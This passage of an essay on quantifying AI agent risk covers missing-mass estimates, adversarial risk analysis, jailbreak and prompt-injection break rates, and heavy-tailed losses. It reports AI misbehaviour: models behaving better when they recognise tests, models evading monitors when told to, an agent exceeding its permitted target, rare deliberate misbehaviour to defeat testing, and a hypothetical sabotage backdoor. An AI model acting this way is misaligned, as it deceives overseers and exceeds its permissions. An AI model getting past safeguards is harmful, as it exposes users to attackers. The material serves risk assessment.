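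Böhme's scheme treats each input to a program as an animal, whose species is the path it takes through the code together with whether it crashed. If no input has crashed, every species that includes a crash is still undiscovered. The chance that the next input crashes is therefore at most the missing mass, which is the total probability of all undiscovered species. This gives the tester an upper limit on the chance of a crash from counts of ordinary behaviour alone.

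Böhme tried this on a widely used image library. After 12 hours the fuzzer had produced 63.6 million inputs and no crashes. Only 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.8 in a million. He then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. Estimates for the same program agreed within a factor of about ten, while those for different programs differed by a factor of a thousand or more. This suggests that the estimate reflects a real property of the program, although all ten estimates for a program could agree and still be wrong.

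Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, ran a purely random fuzzer on eight programs, estimated the probability that the next test would reach new code, then ran as many tests again and counted how many did. In seven of the eight programs, the average error of the Good-Turing estimate was larger than the quantity it was meant to estimate. The estimate was usually too high, because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In one example, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing divides that number by the 100 inputs, which gives an impossible probability of more than 10.

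Their remedy is to count the tests that contain something seen only once, instead of the things themselves. In the illustration, that gives 3 in 100. In one run on a font library, 425 pieces of code had appeared only once after 24 hours, but they came from only 59 tests. Of the next batch of tests, 58 reached new code. Across the eight programs, the median error fell to a fifth of its previous value. For the coding agent, if three of the six kinds of failure seen only once came from a single task that went badly wrong, only four tasks contain such a failure, and the estimate falls from 200 tasks a month to about 130.

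The estimated chance of seeing new behaviour is still only a loose upper limit on the chance of seeing a new failure. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs that random inputs could find. Even their improved estimate overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350 on average, because most newly reached code is harmless.

The company could try to copy Böhme's scheme in full by labelling each task with the sequence of actions that the agent took. However, two long programming tasks rarely follow the same sequence, so nearly every label would be a one-off and the upper limit would be close to 100 percent. With very broad labels there might be no one-offs, and the estimate would be zero, which would add nothing to what the company already knew from the rule of three. Sorting only the misbehaviour avoids both extremes, but it relies on reviewers to recognise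 misbehaviour.

Böhme also borrowed formulas for predicting what further testing would achieve. If $f_2$ kinds have appeared exactly twice, the number of kinds still unseen is at least about

$$f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

and after $m$ more tests, the missing mass should be about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}\left(\frac{n f_0}{n f_0 + f_1}\right)^{m+1}$$

Suppose three of the agent's kinds of failure appeared exactly twice. Then an estimated six or more kinds remain unseen, and another 30,000 tests should cut the estimate from 200 tasks a month to about 74. The real fall would probably be smaller, since six is a minimum. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice their sample size.

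### When the search learns from what it finds

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each kind stays the same from one test to the next. Most modern fuzzers deliberately change these probabilities. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations of it, which makes rare behaviour easier to find. The estimate then understates the chance of another discovery, because it relies on earlier tests, when rare behaviour was harder to reach.

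In his 2018 experiments, which used a fuzzer of this kind, Böhme found that the bias was large in the first hours and shrank as discoveries slowed. The slowdown was sometimes misleading. In the image library, discoveries seemed to level off, but then the fuzzer found many more paths within a short time.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later concluded that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. An engineer who trusted them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk they reported. The paper also proposed two corrected estimators. When Lee and Böhme tried these on eight programs, one was at least 100 times too low on every program. The other was between 10 and 100 times too high on average, and counting tests instead of pieces of code improved it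 only somewhat. Neither is reliable enough to set a precise limit, although an estimate that is too high is at least safe.

Following up every odd result will find more failures in the coding agent than drawing tasks at random, so the company should want testers to do it. But only the randomly drawn tasks belong in the Good-Turing calculation, and even then the result applies only to ordinary use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) limits its claim about security to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose tools are no more efficient.

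### A probability without an impact

Missing mass gives the probability of an unseen kind of failure but not its impact. The company can now estimate that the blank row in its table covers about 200 tasks a month, but it also needs their average cost. If each costs 100 dollars to put right, the row comes to 20,000 dollars a month. If one of them is a breach that costs 5 million dollars, the row comes to about 5 million. The 30,000 tests without a severe failure limit severe cases to about 100 a month, which is too high to rule out one such breach. All six kinds of failure seen only once were minor, so the typical new kind is probably minor too, but the average cost may depend on the worst one.

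Very rare disasters barely affect the estimate. Suppose an unlisted failure happens once in 100 million tasks and costs 1 billion dollars. It adds only 0.01 to the 200 tasks a month, but adds 10 million dollars a month to the expected harm. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare kinds already seen contain almost all the information about the kinds not yet seen. His experiments support this for paths through code, where the unseen paths were much like the rare ones. They are not evidence that an agent's small lapses can be used to predict how often it will cause a catastrophe.

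### Can an event that nobody can describe have a probability?

Some people would object that the probability of an unseen kind of failure cannot be estimated at all. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI presents a deeper difficulty, because people cannot even list the events. In the standard mathematics, a probability applies to events that someone can describe and tell apart. If nobody can say what the possible outcomes are, there seems to be nothing to assign a probability to.

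The objection is too strong as a claim about probability in general. "The next task will show a kind of misbehaviour that is not on the list" is a clear event, because reviewers can tell whether it happened by comparing the task with the list, without having described the new kind beforehand. This event, the listed kinds and the absence of misbehaviour together cover every possibility. Similarly, an ecologist can estimate the chance that the next beetle belongs to a species not yet caught without knowing what that species looks like. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row uses the same idea, and the Good-Turing estimate gives a probability for it.

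The objection is much stronger where the Good-Turing method has no data. Assessors can estimate the average harm from failures that nobody can describe only by guessing that they resemble known ones. The method also needs many trials under stable conditions, so it is of little use for an event that could happen only once, or for a new model that behaves differently from the one tested. An assessor can still state a probability in these cases as a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick allowed, but the tests could do little to correct it.

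Carpenter and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on numbers. They propose to describe more of the events.

### Imagining failures on purpose

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three groups: those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that people have observed. Events can move only towards the observed group. Waiting to observe them all would take far too long, so they propose deliberately moving events out of the unimagined group.

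Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write detailed stories about invented events involving AI. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for events that have already happened, publish the result, and write another story. The proposal is modelled on a US government programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One of that programme's scenarios describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and gives the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

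The combined estimate is a sum of the same form as the one for the coding agent:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\text{observed}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\xi_k$$

Here $\hat\lambda_k$ is the estimated number of events of type $k$ in a given period, and $\hat\xi_k$ is the average loss per event. The method has no term for unimagined events, so even when applied perfectly it assigns them zero risk.

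Deliberate sabotage is an imagined event in this scheme. Suppose a writer at the company describes how the agent, while updating a customer's payment system, adds a hidden way to approve false transactions. The underwriters judge that something like this happens once in 500 million tasks and costs 20 million dollars, which adds 40,000 dollars a month to the table. If an analyst who never did such exercises would still have thought of this case with probability $\pi$, the analyst's total is too low by an average of $(1-\pi) \times 40{,}000$ dollars a month.

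Carpenter and colleagues use this comparison to show that speculation improves the estimate. The result follows largely from their assumptions. They measure the other analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, and they assume that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters consistently guessed too low, more stories would not correct them, because no event would have occurred to reveal the mistake. The model describes well what speculation could add, but it is not evidence that underwriters can estimate losses from events that have not occurred.

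Detail also makes a scenario's frequency harder to estimate. Knowing the street corner and the wind direction makes it easier to calculate the damage from an attack, and the insurers in the government exercise mainly had to estimate losses. But an attack with exactly those details will almost certainly never happen, so to get a useful frequency, underwriters have to decide which similar events the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping events, the sum counts some of the harm twice.

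Carpenter and colleagues keep the people who write the stories apart from the underwriters, so that a vivid story isn't given too high a probability. They worry that regulators could ban a useful system because of one frightening but implausible scenario. They also mention the opposite danger, that people who have imagined many disasters may become too sure they have imagined nearly all of them. Their rule is to keep writing stories as long as the next one is worth the effort, but this is hard to apply because the next story's value depends on a catastrophe nobody has thought of yet.

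People who try to imagine failures without a guide tend to think of familiar ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides four headings meant to lead assessors to less obvious failures: capabilities, knowledge, means of action and areas of impact. For the coding agent, assessors might combine the ability to write software packages, knowledge of how other companies install them, and permission to publish them. This combination suggests a failure that the company had not listed, in which the agent publishes a faulty package and thousands of other companies install it automatically.

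The assessors then trace the chain of causes from the system to the harm, working in both directions. They rate likelihood and severity in bands as wide as powers of ten, because data on new kinds of harm are too scarce for anything finer. Ten entries under each of the four headings would give 10,000 combinations, so assessors have to sample from them. An AI system may also find routes to harm that its assessors missed, and an update may open new ones. For risks that nobody can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "ample buffer" in the assessed risk.

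The company could use the ecologists' method again to estimate roughly how many failure classes its list is missing. Suppose ten teams work separately and together name 60 classes, of which 20 come from only one team and 10 from exactly two. The formula for unseen kinds gives 20²/(2×10), so teams like these would eventually name about 20 more classes. If every team had named the same 60, the list would look nearly complete. But teams with the same training may overlook the same failures, and then their agreement would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

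### The chance that the assessment is wrong

Every estimate so far depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

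$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total chance of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

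A stated risk of one in a million can also be much too low. Suppose the company's safety team gives that figure for a disastrous act of sabotage in the coming year, and the chance of a flaw is again 1 in 1,000. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 100, the total risk is about 11 in a million.

The correction matters only when the stated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. A flaw of this size might raise a risk of 10 percent to 10.001 percent, which would change nobody's decision. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of particle experiments spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to justify treating that number as the actual chance of disaster.

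Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw might just as well make the true risk lower than the estimate as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly any other value would be higher.

Estimating the chance of a flaw is harder. Ord and colleagues report that about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers had been retracted, and that a statistical model estimated the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Since many serious errors never lead to a retraction, the true rate of flaws should be higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. At that rate, an assessment with 100 calculations would have about a 10 percent chance of at least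 one mistake, though many mistakes would not change the conclusion.

An assessment built on a list of failures can also omit a whole class of failure, as the early lists for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle did. Accidents are more likely where analysts missed something, so serious gaps are less common in typical assessments than these cases suggest. Even so, the cases suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a very optimistic estimate of the chance that a list of the ways an AI agent can fail has a serious gap.

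Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the question of whether an argument is sound into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the three probabilities. For the coding agent's test record, the theory is ordinary probability and the calculation is short, so errors in either are unlikely. The weak point is the model, which assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that reviewers notice every severe failure.

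Suppose the company passes 3 million tests without a severe failure, which limits the rate to 1 in 1,000,000, or one failure a month. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the tests do not resemble real use, in which case the rate could be 1 in 10,000. The combined rate is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000, or about 11 failures a month. If the company passed 30 million tests without a severe failure, the figure would fall only to about 10. Past a certain point, the company learns more by checking whether its tests are realistic than by running more of them.

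Any argument may be flawed, so some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces it. Suppose the company also has engineers inspect the filter and the permissions, and they argue from the design that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000. If this argument also has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent, and the combined rate drops to about 2 failures a month. This works only if flaws in the two arguments are independent. If the engineers and the testers share the same idea of what a severe failure looks like, both groups would miss a failure that does not fit it.

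## What happens to the probability when someone is searching for the failure?

The rates in the coding agent's table describe tasks that arrive by chance, where the agent leaks credentials only when a customer happens to give it a task that triggers the leak. But a thief who wants the credentials will send one task after another until something works. An adaptive attacker is a person or system that searches for failures in this way and learns from each attempt.

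### The arithmetic of a search

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000,000, an attacker who makes a million tries has a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw. Three million tries raise the chance to 95 percent, which is the rule of three applied to the attacker's search.

The attacker can then repeat the success. In ordinary use, a million tasks produce one leak on average, and that leak costs 500,000 dollars. Suppose an attacker finds a task that causes the leak every time, and the company closes the hole only after 40 customers have lost their credentials. Those leaks cost 20 million dollars. Ordinary use would take more than three years to do the same damage.

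An attacker who learns from each attempt may need far fewer tries than one who guesses at random. If a lock has 20 two-position switches and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations opens it, a thief who sets the switches at random will need about a million tries on average. But if the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the thief can set the switches one by one and needs at most 20 flips. Any information a system reveals about how close an attempt came can help an attacker in the same way. Fuzzers that learn from their own discoveries made the Good-Turing estimate too low for the same reason.

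### Break rates over many tries

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will get past a model's safeguards. The table shows this rate for three models from November 2026, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent.

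| Model | Chemical, one try | Chemical, 50 tries | Biological, one try | Biological, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, model this by giving each request its own probability $P$ of a safe answer. The chance of at least one unsafe answer in $k$ tries at the same request, averaged over requests, is then

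$$\Pi_k = 1 - E[P^k]$$

Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2.8 percent of the time. The average is still 1.4 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 50 tries at a randomly chosen request is now 38 percent, and more tries can never raise it above 50 percent. If 1.4 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, repetition doesn't help the attacker. For a given average, blind repetition works best when every request is equally vulnerable, so the 50-try columns show the most it could achieve.

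In experiments on open models, Halder and colleagues found that when the request contains no adversarial text, the chance that all $k$ answers are safe shrinks only as a power of $k$, so halving it might take four times as many tries. When they added adversarial text, the chance fell exponentially in $k$ for weaker models, because even the safest requests then had some chance of an unsafe answer.

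Tests of agents show the same slowdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while it works. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.05 percent of attempts succeeded with Anthropic's extra detectors switched on. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 18 did. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, at least one success would be nearly certain within 25 independent attempts, but the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent.

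Learning, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time with a single message and 24.68 percent over a conversation of several messages. The attacker's training matters even more. Anthropic repeated the coding test with a stronger version of the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the extra detectors, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Against Fable 5.1 it rose from 9.26 to 56.87 percent, so Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less safe against the stronger one. (An older model answered many of the requests in these tests, as it does for customers, but many of Anthropic's products also run the detectors.)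 A break rate therefore applies to a model facing a particular attacker, and is a poor guide to how the model would do against a better one.

People also differ in how likely they are to succeed. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages got past the safeguards. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If everyone had the same 2.8 percent chance with each message, a person who sent that many would be practically certain to succeed at least once. But all the successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages.

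### Effort to the first success

An attacker has to find a flaw only once, so the effort it takes to find it is often more informative than the share of attempts that work. Software companies learn something about this effort from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each new flaw they report. If a large reward attracts no reports, flaws are probably hard to find. Gray Swan's contests work similarly, and the company has paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

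*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a single technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers searched with an automated toolkit. In July 2026 they estimated that it would cost an attacker with the toolkit 58 dollars to find one that worked in every field on Grok 4.5, and less than 300 dollars on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

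The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long experts take to break a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried. Davies also reports that more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and attributes the gains in robustness to the work developers put into safeguards.

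The company can compare the cost of searching for a failure with what an attacker stands to gain. Suppose a set of stolen credentials is worth 2,000 dollars. If the search costs 58 dollars, the first theft covers that cost many times over. If it costs 14,000 dollars, the attacker needs seven thefts to break even, so the company could make the attack unprofitable by closing each hole before the seventh. The company could not work this out from a success rate of 1.4 percent per attempt.

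Some of these effort estimates are probably too high. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The price can also fall without any change to the model, because once someone publishes a technique, other attackers can use it for free. Some techniques that worked against the weakest models used components that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes.

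An unsuccessful search gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find a failure. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks, spent about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If testers like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady hourly rate, the rule of three implies, with 95 percent confidence, that finding one takes at least about 25 hours on average. But the rate may rise over time as testers learn.

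OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines the two kinds of measure. It reports robustness for different attacker budgets, and counts the model as successful at a budget of $n$ attempts only if the model withstands all $n$.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Security planners often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used a method of this type to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that such methods can lead planners to spend money in the wrong places.

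Multiplying average threat, vulnerability and cost can give the wrong risk because these factors are often correlated. Suppose a breach of either of two products would cost 1 million dollars. The first product's filter is down every other week, and attackers who can see this strike only in those weeks. Threat and vulnerability both average one half, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 250,000 dollars a week. The true figure is 500,000, because every attack comes when the filter is down. The second product is attacked in 60 percent of weeks, and 60 percent of attacks succeed regardless of the week, so its expected loss is 360,000 dollars a week. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the second product as the greater risk, although the first loses more.

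Attackers also choose their targets after seeing the defences. Suppose an attacker can reach the coding agent by route A, which works 30 percent of the time, or route B, which works 20 percent of the time, and a success costs the company 1 million dollars either way. All past attacks used A. The company can afford either to close A completely or to cut the success rate of both routes to 15 percent. If it closes A, the attacker would switch to B, and the expected loss would be 200,000 dollars per attack. Cutting both success rates to 15 percent would reduce the expected loss to 150,000 dollars. If the company assumed that attackers would keep using A, it would wrongly conclude that closing A removes the whole risk.

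According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against those responses.

This requires knowing what the attacker wants and can do. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims, which is seldom true when one side is a criminal. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as a way to avoid this assumption while still treating the attacker as someone who thinks ahead. The method is used to advise only the defender, and it treats the attacker's choice as uncertain.

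*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) explains the procedure. The defender writes down the attacker's options and estimates, for each one, the attacker's chances and rewards. As these are guesses, the defender gives each a probability distribution, draws many possible attackers from the distributions, and works out which attack each of them would prefer. How often an attack comes out on top is its probability:

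$$\Pr(a \mid d) = \Pr\Big(a = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{o} P_A(o \mid x, d)\, U_A(x, o)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the defence, $o$ an outcome, $P_A$ the attacker's probabilities and $U_A$ the value the attacker places on each outcome. The defender repeats the calculation for every defence and picks the one with the smallest expected loss.

For example, suppose an attack on the coding agent costs 14,000 dollars to prepare and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The company doesn't know what a success is worth to the attacker, so it treats every value from 0 to 100,000 dollars as equally likely. The attack pays only if a success is worth more than about 46,700 dollars, so 53 percent of possible attackers would try it. If each success causes a 1 million dollar loss, the expected loss is 160,000 dollars. If the company halves the success rate to 15 percent, the attack pays only above about 93,300 dollars, so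 only about 7 percent would try it and the expected loss falls to 10,000 dollars. The product formula with the threat fixed at 53 percent would have given 80,000 dollars, because it leaves out the attackers who are deterred.

The answer depends heavily on the guess about the attacker. If a success could be worth up to 1 million dollars, about 91 percent of attackers would still try after the improvement, and the expected loss would be about 136,000 dollars instead of 10,000. The method assumes that attackers pick whatever pays best on average, which a vandal or an angry former employee may not do. Even so, a company using it has to write these assumptions down where others can dispute them, whereas a single number for "threat" would hide them.

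### Few and limited attackers

Some critics think security planners exaggerate the threat from attackers. Mueller's *Hardly Existential* objects to the US government's picture of terrorists as relentless, patient and flexible. In *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an analysis that rated terrorism about as dangerous as home appliances. Terrorists in the United States and Canada would have to kill 35 times as many people before the annual risk of death from terrorism reached 1 in 100,000, a level at which regulators begin to find risks unacceptable.

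There are reasons to expect AI attackers to be limited too. Anthropic points out that its automated attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker does not know the target in advance. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. If each attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of success and each failure has a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is about 22 percent, even with unlimited attempts.

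But the comparison with terrorism is weak in one respect. Every bombing takes people, materials and planning, whereas an attacker who has found a flaw in an AI system can repeat the attack with almost no effort and share it with people who could not have found the flaw themselves. So the number of skilled attackers limits how soon someone finds the flaw much more than it limits the harm that follows. Automation also makes a shortage of skilled attackers less of a limit, since FAR.AI's toolkit tried several hundred thousand prompts by itself. And attackers who fail against one model may switch to another, as FAR.AI notes, so a strong safeguard may move some of the harm to a weaker system.

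These facts are better used as inputs than as a reason to go back to the rate per task. The coding agent's company could count how many accounts its staff have caught probing the agent and estimate how much each could spend. A company whose agent handles hobby projects may find that nobody has a reason to attack the agent, in which case the ordinary failure rates are a fair guide.

### When the model responds to being tested

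When outsiders search for failures, the failure rate in real use is higher than random tests suggest. Even without an attacker, tests can underestimate the failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

OpenAI based a test on an earlier incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising this sort of test. OpenAI later added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on test awareness.

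Test awareness changes how many tests count. If the model recognises a fraction $q$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, only $(1-q)n$ of the $n$ tests say anything about real use, and the upper bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

If the coding agent recognised 90 percent of its 30,000 test tasks as tests, the clean record would count as only 3,000 tests, and the bound would rise from 100 unseen failures a month to 1,000. This assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless test tasks equally often, but a task that offers an easy chance to plant a flaw may look more staged than an ordinary bug fix. If the model recognises all such tasks, the tests give no upper bound on the rate of sabotage, and running more of them would not help. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have taught the model to behave well in situations that look like tests.

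Developers have measured test awareness mainly by counting how often models mention it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models. The count is a minimum, because a model can treat a task as a test without saying so. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness.

Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other transcripts, the model treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, so test awareness can also make a model look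 worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to an early version of the model, and to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases do not show how common unspoken awareness is.

A model could also defeat a test by deliberately misbehaving only very rarely. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action in 1 percent of their answers. When the prompt gave them neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for producing it, none of them took the action in 4,000 answers, though an accurate model would have taken it about 40 times. Models seem to be poor at this for now. But some behaviours may be rare for other reasons, and Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of test conversations could characterise the rarest ones well.

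A model has more difficulty telling a test from real use when the test's tasks come from real use. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often its monitors flagged more serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 48 percent to 0 on the purpose-built test. The two results cover different behaviour, so the difference does not prove that Astra recognised the purpose-built test. The monitors may also miss some failures, since OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when told to try. Even so, the coding agent's company would learn more about its own failure rates from a test based on real tasks, and it already has a million tasks a month to draw on.

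## How should impact be weighted when a few rare outcomes do most of the harm?

Tests on real tasks would give the company a better failure rate, but it still has to multiply that rate by an average impact. The limit of 5 million dollars a month for unseen severe failures was calculated from 100 failures at an average of 50,000 dollars. Suppose instead that 50,000 dollars is the least such a failure can cost, and that a few cost far more.

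### Averages in a heavy tail

A distribution of harm has a heavy tail when rare, very large events make up much of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_m$ is the minimum loss and $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. At an exponent of 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. At an exponent of 1, it is only ten times as rare. The average loss is

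$$E[X] = \frac{\alpha\, x_m}{\alpha - 1}$$

as long as $\alpha$ is above 1. At exactly 1, losses between 1 million and 10 million dollars add about 115,000 dollars to the average, losses between 10 million and 100 million add another 115,000, and so does every later tenfold step. The average therefore has no finite value, and below 1 each step adds more than the last.

| Tail exponent | Median loss, in dollars | Average loss, in dollars | Expected harm from 100 failures a month, in dollars | Share of failures that cause half the harm |
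|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 in 4 |
| 1.5 | 79,000 | 150,000 | 15 million | 1 in 8 |
| 1.1 | 94,000 | 550,000 | 55 million | 1 in 2,048 |
| 1 | 100,000 | no finite value | no finite value | none |

The typical failure costs about the same in every row of the table. With a tail exponent of 1.1, though, half the expected harm comes from the 1 failure in 2,048 that costs more than 51 million dollars. Even with 100 failures a month, more than half of all years would include no failure that large. In those years, the average loss per failure would be about 275,000 dollars, half the true average.

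AI agents have too short a loss history to estimate a power-law exponent with confidence, so analysts look to similar fields. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines attacks on cryptocurrency systems, where fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses. The paper fits a power law with an exponent of 1.33. If 1.33 is the tail exponent, the average loss is four times the minimum. But some statisticians quote the exponent of the density, which is higher by one. In that case, the tail exponent would be 0.33 and the average loss would be infinite. The paper's test of fit also gave a p-value below 0.001, which normally counts against the fitted curve. The concentration of losses is therefore firmer evidence than the exponent.

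Losses from AI may also be growing more correlated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds a separate term for such events to an insurer's calculation. Suppose the coding agent has 10,000 customers, and once in a hundred years a faulty update costs each of them 50,000 dollars. That adds 5 million dollars a year to the expected harm, less than the 8.4 million from the two measured classes, but the loss comes all at once, as 500 million dollars. The paper uses Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost more than 460 million dollars, to mark the upper end of the range of losses, not the average.

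Past losses are also a poor guide because attackers have different goals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes attackers who want money from those who want destruction. Attackers who want money cause most recorded incidents and tend to choose peripheral targets. Suppose 1 in 200 successful attacks on the coding agent comes from a saboteur who does 100 million dollars of damage, while thieves never cost more than 1 million. Sabotage then accounts for all of the worst 0.5 percent of losses. Yet a record of 100 successful attacks would have a 61 percent chance of containing no sabotage.

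### Curves and matrices

Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve to a single average for this reason. An exceedance curve gives the yearly chance of at least one loss above each size. If failures arrive independently at a rate of $\Lambda$ a year and their costs follow a Pareto distribution, that chance is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda (x_m/x)^{\alpha}}$$

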